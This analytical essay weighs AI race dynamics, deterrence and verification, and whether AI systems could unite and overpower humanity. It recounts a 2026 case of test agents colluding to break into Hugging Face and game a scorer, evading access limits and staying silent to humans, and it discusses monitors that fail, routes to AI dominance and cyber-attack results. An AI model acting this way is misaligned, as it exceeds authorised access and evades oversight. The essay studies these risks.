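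Secrecy also weakens deterrence. If developers mistake sabotage for bad luck, they will start again without learning how determined their rival is to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but the more a state reveals about its methods, the easier those methods are to block.

Even a clear threat may not deter a government that expects to win. Suppose it values success at *G* and would lose *L* if its rivals ruined the project. Trying is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above *G* / (*G* + *L*).

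| Value of success | Cost of a ruined project | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | over 91 per cent |
| 10 | 10 | over 50 per cent |
| 10 | 90 | over 10 per cent |

To deter a leader, sabotage has to be far more certain than nuclear retaliation does, because losing a data centre is much less terrible than losing a nuclear war. Attackers could strengthen the threat by targeting the leader's other assets, but this increases the risk of war. Even if the threat deterred nobody, sabotage could physically stop the project, but it would have to keep working. If sabotage stops nine projects in ten, a leader that tries five times has a 41 per cent chance of completing at least one.

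Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, especially if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing better cyberweapons, so that nobody has to use missiles, and building data centres far from cities. These measures would save lives in an attack, but the attacker still wouldn't know how its victim would respond.

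Sabotage therefore looks more useful for delaying a leader than for holding it back permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they want states to use the time to develop inspections.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more optimistic about agreement in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The paper responds to the argument that the United States must race to superintelligence because the first country to build it will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument, and try to show that it makes racing extremely dangerous even for the winner.

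The first danger is war. Rivals who expected the leader to dominate them once it built superintelligence would have reason to attack before it finished. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, and it wouldn't need to race either. It could try to hide the project, but a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win themselves, but then they would have to be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work by spying, its advantage disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

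The leader could also lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every other army could defeat its owner's army too. Its abilities would have to grow very fast, or rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. Such fast growth would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to seize power at home.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the prize is so large. It has less force against a government that is confident it can control its AI and doubts that anyone would attack. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider defeat as bad as extinction, they will build it. Holding back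 would be the better choice only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, and a reliable agreement might persuade them of that.

Katzke and Futerman call the race between states a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Even very imperfect verification could then work, though this conclusion depends on invented payoffs.

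### A model of racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) calculates the payoffs from explicit assumptions. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins both states. If the winner paused, there is no such risk, but pausing makes a state slower. The results depend on four things:

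- how far one state is ahead;
- how much better it is to win than to lose;
- how uncertain the outcome of the race is;
- *C*, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, divided by the value of a safe victory.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with fairly little uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. When *C* is 3, meaning that disaster is three times as bad as victory is good, the model gives each state these average payoffs.

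| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does better to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races, so this is again a trust dilemma. But a state should now pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to do the same, which requires much more trust than the earlier threshold of one in nine.

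The model has four "strategic worlds", and its assumptions determine which one applies. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it. The formulas in the appendix give the following ranges for *C*.

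| Strategic world | Equal rivals | One state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

If two states are equally matched, pausing is therefore in each one's interest regardless of what the other does only if disaster is about nine times as bad as victory is good. A government that took human extinction seriously might well think it is. Greater uncertainty about the outcome also makes pausing more attractive. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to change who wins.

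When both states "pause" in this model, one still wins, and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Pausing therefore means proceeding carefully, and the model has no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence. Each state also chooses only once, whereas a real government could pause for a year and then race when its rival least expected it. More competitors would probably make a pause less likely.

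The result depends on what governments believe about *C*, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents evidence that concern is rising. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Several governments have set up institutes to study AI safety, and in 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share their safety test results. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so public concern doesn't reliably change what a government does.

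### Whether China is racing

In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing can start a race. Rendall and colleagues think Americans may be making this mistake. They see little evidence in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a race. Many of these people work for technology companies, which benefit if the government fears falling behind. The US government has also not consistently acted as if it were in such a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

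States' public behaviour is limited evidence, because a state that hoped to win might hide its effort. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion, though the Chinese government may not share that plan.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share their research on keeping AI under control. The United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too. Sharing such research needs no treaty or inspectors. It would reduce the danger from an AI that escaped control, but not from a state that kept control of its AI and used it for conquest.

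### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Countries that believed this would have less to fear from losing the race. If the loser in the model above kept 30 per cent of the value of winning instead of nothing, equal rivals could sustain a joint pause with *C* as low as 0.8, and at 5.9 each would pause whatever the other did.

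The obstacle is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a believable promise about future behavior. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The country's intentions might also change, because new leaders may take office or power may corrupt the current ones. Spending money to prove good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

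Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might reassure a rival. Some could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were on the way.

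Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressor might seize the chips by force, but it would have to attack its rival at the same moment. A state could also build a weapon that physically cannot fire except in response to an attack. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

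Their best argument is that a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then abuse it. If reassurance reduces the chance of abuse to 20 per cent, the overall risk falls from 12.5 per cent to 5 per cent, which may be too low to justify a nuclear war. But once the United States looked certain to get the advantage, the same reassurance would leave a risk of 20 per cent. Promises of restraint therefore work best before anyone is sure who will win.

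### How states could check an agreement

A promise to pause does little if nobody can check whether it is kept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small extra processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove how the chip had behaved and stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply one of these processors, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished chips in detail, perhaps one in a thousand.

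| Chips that a cheat has altered | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 5,000 | over 99 per cent |

Sampling would work well for exposing a large secret project but would be almost useless for finding a single altered chip. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one such chip might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. States would also have to track all the older chips that lack the extra processor. Patell and Guest say the technology may need several more years of development.

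Inspections can fail for political reasons too. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a small problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That seems doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence are trying to reach it by improving the same general-purpose models they sell.

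### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after losing control of their own systems, but the pauses were voluntary and the companies can decide when to end them. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It announced a broader pause in September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

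Competition makes such pauses harder to sustain. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had weakened an earlier promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now stop only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This could make future pauses easier to check for as long as the companies let the evaluators in.

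On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Auditors might find a company ignoring its own rules, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that expected to win the AI race could leave, and foreign developers never joined.

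After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel might prevent a war over an accident or a misunderstood cyberattack. But talking does not commit either country to a pause or let it inspect the other's data centres. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", which gives China little reason to expect the United States to pause.

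## Whether many AI systems would act as one

If neither the United States nor China holds back, several companies and countries may soon own very powerful AI systems. Karnofsky argues that a balance among these owners is no protection if the AI systems side with one another, though each owner might hope that its own systems would defend it against everyone else's.

The number of AI systems that would have to turn on people to overpower them depends on how much of the world's power AI systems hold in total and on what the other AI systems do. If strength adds up and all people stand together, the attackers outweigh the defenders once they hold more than the following share of all AI power.

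| Share of the world's power held by AI systems | If the other AI systems defend people | If the other AI systems stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | impossible | impossible |
| 60 per cent | 83 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 63 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 53 per cent | 5 per cent |

While people hold most of the power, AI systems would be the weaker side even if they all revolted. Once AI systems hold nearly all the power, a small minority of them could win if the rest did nothing. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems across the world join in, but such an attack wouldn't need that many. Rival AIs protect people only if they are willing to fight for people or at least warn them.

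### Why AI systems might unite

The simplest reason to expect many AI systems to act as one is that many of them would be copies. A company can run millions of copies of one model, all produced by the same training. If their goal is a certain kind of future, it should not matter which copy brings it about, a degree of agreement that is rare among human allies.

AI systems could also communicate better than people do. One system can send another its complete working notes in seconds. Some researchers expect that advanced systems could even merge, by jointly building a successor that pursued a mixture of both their goals. This would solve the commitment problem, because neither could then cheat the other.

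Copies of an AI system might be able to cooperate without communicating. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows that the other reasons exactly as he does can expect both to make the same choice. He should then cooperate, because betraying the other would mean that both betray. This argument is strongest for identical copies and gets weaker as the systems differ.

Finally, AI systems might share a grievance, because people own them and can retrain, replace or delete them, whatever goals the systems have. Two systems that agreed about nothing else could still agree that they would be safer if people lost that power.

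### Barnett's answers

Barnett doubts that AI systems will be so alike. Competing companies train their own models, and further training for particular uses makes even one company's systems differ. He also sees no strong argument that copies would automatically side with one another. Each copy may care about what happens to itself in particular, which could make them rivals, like two brothers who each want to inherit the farm.

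Barnett thinks the argument that AI systems would coordinate because they reason alike overlooks what usually makes coordination hard. People in a large organisation may agree on its aims and still duplicate work, wait for one another and act on old information. These problems tend to get worse as an organisation grows, and a clever decision theory does not remove them.

Barnett expects AI systems to overcome such problems gradually. He thinks that when people hand over control, AI systems will probably coordinate only somewhat better than humans do, and that people would see power concentrating in time to pull back. One critic objected that developers already merge models by combining the numbers that training produces. Barnett replied that by merging he meant two agents becoming one that pursues the values of both, and he doubted that combining the numbers reliably does this.

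He takes the shared grievance more seriously and proposes legal rights as a remedy. His answer about gradual change depends on people acting on what they see. Another critic pointed out that the harm from climate change has long been visible, yet many people still oppose doing anything costly about it.

### Sharing a task, a goal or a loyalty

AI systems can cooperate for different reasons. Systems that share a task help each other to get it done. For example, two programs looking for the same software bug will share findings, but have no reason to continue once they find the bug. Systems that share a goal work toward the same state of the world, so they will cooperate across many tasks for as long as that goal requires it. Systems that share a loyalty would help each other even when doing so damaged their own work and served somebody else's purpose.

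AI systems could sustain an alliance against humanity only if they shared a goal that conflicted with human control, or if their loyalty to one another outweighed their obedience to people. An observer who sees two systems exchanging notes can't tell whether either is why they are cooperating. The observer has to see what the systems do when helping each other means giving something up, or when their interests conflict.

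### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Each agent was a single run of an AI model with its own task and computer, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 records of what agents did, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report. It also limited the dates they examined (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

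OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

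They mostly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had cheated. They hoped to find clues about this scorer in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

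Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
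| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

The investigators had little time to check this sorting, so the exact figures may be wrong. But nearly every agent had a reason related to its own test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues do not separately describe the roughly 500 board users that never joined. At most about 50 of them were among those 533, so most were not established users when the attack started. Some may have finished before it began or arrived after it faded, so they should not all be counted as objectors. The investigators did find one agent that called the attack malicious and decided not to take part.

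### How much the agents would give up for one another

Some of the agents' behavior looks like loyalty. They often shared discoveries they had no further use for, and wrote about helping the "collective". Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others would learn more about the scorer. The investigators did not notice any agents leaving the common work to others, although this would have been easy.

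However, the volunteers often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budgets, and some volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer. Suppose an experiment would raise each of 600 other agents' chance of passing by one percentage point, which amounts to six extra passes. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of passing should volunteer if it cared about another agent's success one six-hundredth as much as its own. With a 50 per cent chance, it would have to care one twelfth as much.

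The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own part minutes before finishing, because it decided the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Another agent had a large budget left and hesitated to end its run early for the group. It agreed after others urged it to and it had concluded that its own prospects were probably close to nothing anyway.

The agents also lost little by sharing, because most of what they shared was information. An agent that passes on a trick can still use it, and one agent's success did not prevent another's. AI systems that had overthrown humanity would have to divide land, energy and computing hardware, and whatever one system took would be unavailable to the others. Agents in the incident did quarrel when they needed the same thing at the same time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one complaining that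 another was blocking its queue of jobs and had ignored requests to pause.

An experiment could distinguish loyalty from convenience better than the incident does. Researchers could give agents from different developers conflicting tasks that each has a fair chance of completing alone, then arrange for helping another agent to reduce the helper's own chance of success. Agents that cooperate only when they share a task should then stop helping, whereas loyal agents would continue.

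### How well they coordinated

The agents organised themselves quickly. They divided the work, and one of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. They made rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing it. One agent held back a replacement file because a teammate was in charge of it. It waited for the teammate to reply, announced a countdown, and acted only when nobody objected.

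At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed something risky, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work, even though it had asked for the work to be left alone. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". This supports Barnett's point that agreeing on an aim does not make coordination easy, though 700 imperfectly coordinated agents still broke into a company.

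The agents also trusted one another too much, often accepting goals without asking where they came from. For more than four days, any agent could post under another's name, and one eventually did by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages with a cryptographic code that the others could check, but at least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the code. An opponent who could write on the board might have spread false orders, much as Qin spread the rumour that broke up the alliance of 247 BCE. The signatures would have made this harder, so the opportunity might not have lasted.

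OpenAI believes that its own training led to the unauthorised messages. It trains some agents to work in teams, and agents that were not permitted to do this seem to have picked up the habit. On this account, the agents cooperated because they had learned that cooperation gets results, and they would not have needed any fellow feeling as AI systems. Other developers have the same commercial reason to train agents for teamwork, so agents trained by different companies may differ less in this respect than Barnett expects. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

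Two different models cooperated in the Hugging Face attack. An internal OpenAI research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, for about 5 per cent. Because both models came from OpenAI and were taking the same test, their cooperation doesn't show that agents from rival companies would join forces.

### Whether people noticed in time

Events at OpenAI before the attack partly bear out Barnett's prediction that coordination would improve in steps that people could see. They also show OpenAI failing to act on what its staff saw:

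- On 12 May an agent in training left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed.
- In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board.
- On 27 June staff who were investigating an alert traced it to a test in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents had a new board the next day.

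According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know at the time that the board existed or how important the communication was. The company did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The last step was also much faster than the earlier ones. On 11 July, after an agent found a serious weakness in Hugging Face's systems, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. This resembles the sudden uprising that Karnofsky expects. A supervisor who measured participation the evening before would have badly underestimated how many agents would join.

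Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The attack then faded, which suggests that people could have ended it by switching off the agents. But other agents later rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. A group of AI systems can therefore outlast its members if its written records survive.

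### Why no agent raised the alarm

The agents' failure to alert a human may be more worrying than their cooperation. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned that the task was impossible and concluded, "peers doing it. We should continue." Yet Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

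In a human conspiracy, every extra member is another person who might talk. If each member independently has some chance of giving the group away, the chance that at least one does so grows quickly as the group gets larger.

| Chance that each member tells | Chance of exposure with 10 members | Chance of exposure with 1,200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per cent | 70 per cent |
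| 1 in 100 | 10 per cent | over 99 per cent |

If one copy of a model is disposed to keep quiet about a plot, the others probably are too, so 1,200 copies may be hardly more likely to expose it than one. This removes a safeguard that people have relied on against large conspiracies, which is that each additional member makes exposure more likely.

The agents tried hard to deceive the automated scorer, but the investigators found little sign that they wanted to hide from humans, so they were not necessarily protecting one another from people. Some agents considered reporting what they saw but decided that it was not their job, or that they had nobody to tell because no user was present. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated the other agents there as the proper authority. For example, one that saw a private key in some logs called on the others to contain the leak. Agents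 also let the others overrule their own plans, so peer pressure could restrain an agent as well as encourage it. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first sought the other agents' consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as improper, and the first obeyed.

This kind of silence is much weaker than an alliance against humanity, but it could still help one. Once AI systems held most of the world's power, a hostile minority might need only silence from the other systems.

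The same weakness could affect AI systems that people use to monitor other AI systems. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Having another developer's model analyse the same material would help if its mistakes and biases were different.

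Developers could give every agent a simple way to contact a person, and train it to do so when other agents break the rules. The similarity of copies would then help people, because all of them would be willing to report. If the training failed, however, it would probably fail in all of them.

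## Whether greater intelligence beats greater numbers and resources

AI systems that agreed to turn on humanity would still have to defeat it. People would start with most of the factories, power stations and weapons, and the AI systems' only advantage might be greater intelligence. Two familiar comparisons suggest opposite outcomes. Humans keep tigers in cages, even though a tiger could kill its keeper. But the most intelligent people do not rule the world, and many of them work for someone less intelligent.

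Tigers, like chimpanzees, cannot copy what people know. The gap in intelligence between a brilliant person and an average one is much smaller than the gap between a person and a tiger, and average people far outnumber brilliant ones. An AI only slightly cleverer than people would be in roughly the same position as a brilliant person, unless it had a great many copies. A far cleverer AI would be more like a zookeeper among tigers, but its opponents could read, form alliances and build AI systems of their own.

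### How intelligence turns into power

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of how quality trades off against numbers. If every fighter can shoot at any enemy, then

fighting strength = quality of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

An army outnumbered ten to one therefore needs fighters a hundred times as effective to have an even chance. This favours humanity unless its forces are divided, as Qin's opponents were. Suppose 50 fighters attack 100 who are just as good. If the 100 fight together, they win and about 87 of them survive. If the 50 can meet them ten at a time, they defeat all 100 and about 39 of the attackers survive. The Spaniards in Mexico instead made up for their small numbers by finding local allies.

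Intelligence helps much less with work that has to happen in the physical world. The time a project takes is roughly

time = thinking time ÷ speed of thought + number of tests × length of each test

For example, human engineers might need 12 months of thinking and 12 consecutive month-long tests to develop a new weapon.

| Who develops the weapon | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Human engineers | 24 months |
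| An AI that thinks 100 times faster | 12.1 months |
| An AI that thinks 100 times faster and needs only 3 tests | 3.1 months |

Faster thinking alone only halves the time. An AI gains more by choosing better tests or replacing some of them with simulations. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on, so someone must still measure how a material or living cell behaves if that isn't already known.

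Energy is also a limit, and in practice it depends on the number of power stations and machines, which take time to build. The minimum energy required by physics is seldom the obstacle. Lifting a tonne of steel one kilometre takes at least 9.8 million joules however clever the design, but that is less than three kilowatt-hours, which a household can buy for about a dollar.

Chance is harder for intelligence to overcome. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. The results of plans that depend on how millions of people will react may be similarly hard to predict. A clever agent would prefer plans that work whatever happens, but it might not find any.

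The fastest way around most of these limits is to take over things that people have already built. An AI that can't build a thousand factories in a month might hack into existing ones, buy them or persuade their managers to cooperate. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, hacking and persuasion are the abilities most likely to turn capability into power quickly.

### Six questions about any route to dominance

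In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale proposes examining each claimed route to world domination separately. He asks how plausible the route is, how close the technology is to existing, who could use it, what materials it needs, how long its user must control the AI, and what could counter it. The length of control matters because an employee who controlled a superintelligence for a few hours could do less than a military junta that controlled it for several days.

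Here are rough answers to four of these questions for some of the routes on his list.

| Route | Materials | Who could use it | Time needed | Main counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapons | Computers and an AI model | States, companies, perhaps individuals | Hours to months | Repairs to software, isolation, backups |
| Manipulating people | Computers and ways to contact people | Almost anyone | Weeks to years | Exposure, rival persuaders, rules requiring several approvals |
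| A drone army | Factories, metals, batteries, chips | States and very large companies | Months to years | Detection during construction, other drones, attacks on factories |
| Nanotechnology | Laboratories and unknown equipment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The quickest routes use existing computers and people, but they leave most of the physical world under other people's control. A drone army could hold territory, but rivals would have longer to notice it. An attacker might combine these routes, for instance by hacking someone else's drone factory. The nanotechnology row is mostly blank because nobody knows how to build nanotechnology weapons, so it gives little support to a confident claim in either direction.

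Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities, which work as a threat even if nobody uses them, from covert ones, which fail once others know about them. He expects covert capabilities to do more harm, because their owners can benefit only by using them. Secrecy also prevents full-scale rehearsal, so a covert weapon might first be fully tested in an actual attack.

Against countries with nuclear weapons, a route must also avoid or withstand retaliation. Pimpale lists several ways this could happen: the victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to give the order to retaliate, the attacker might have destroyed the victim's weapons, or the attacker might be able to endure the damage. An AI with copies in many places might endure a nuclear attack better than a state with cities to protect, but it would still need electricity and people or robots to repair its machines.

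Pimpale thinks the first decisive technology would probably be one that people already expect in the next few decades, because familiar technologies are easier to reach and an agent that could win would be reluctant to wait for something better while its rivals caught up. He cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Wells is only one case, and novelists have imagined plenty of weapons that nobody built. But if Pimpale is right, governments can prepare for most plausible routes without guessing what a superintelligence might invent.

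### Whether AI could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American security policy institute, used a similar approach to ask whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and damage to the climate, without considering whether it would want to.

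They concluded that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but would probably leave survivors who could eventually rebuild the population. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate damage to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about and neither could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
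- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

Today's AI systems run on electricity and hardware that people maintain, so an AI that destroyed society too early would also destroy itself. Automating this maintenance would gradually remove that protection.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not need to kill everyone in a single attack. It could gain control of the world first and then take as long as it liked to kill everyone, and past genocides show how vulnerable people are to whoever rules them. This is a strong objection to treating the RAND study as evidence about domination, because a government can surrender while nearly all its citizens are still alive. The study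 is better evidence about sudden extinction by an AI that has not yet taken control, since survivors scattered over the whole Earth would be hard to kill.

### Breaking into computer networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how well these models can attack simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The attacker has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI scores the attacker's progress by nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

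Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

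These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The network had separate areas for company business, management and research. It encrypted or signed its internal traffic and ran software to detect attacks. AISI deliberately left no way in. A model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

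Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to crack the test. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every run it completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

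The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is probably above 78 per cent. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were against the same one.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important differences between the test and a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' security features. Nobody was watching the network or trying to remove the attacker. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. A mistake in its router also gave the models more direct access to protected services than AISI had intended. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack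 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed. Bigger budgets or better supporting software might improve their performance.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy technology chief, says it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had already shown that AI agents could break into a real company. But Haigh warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

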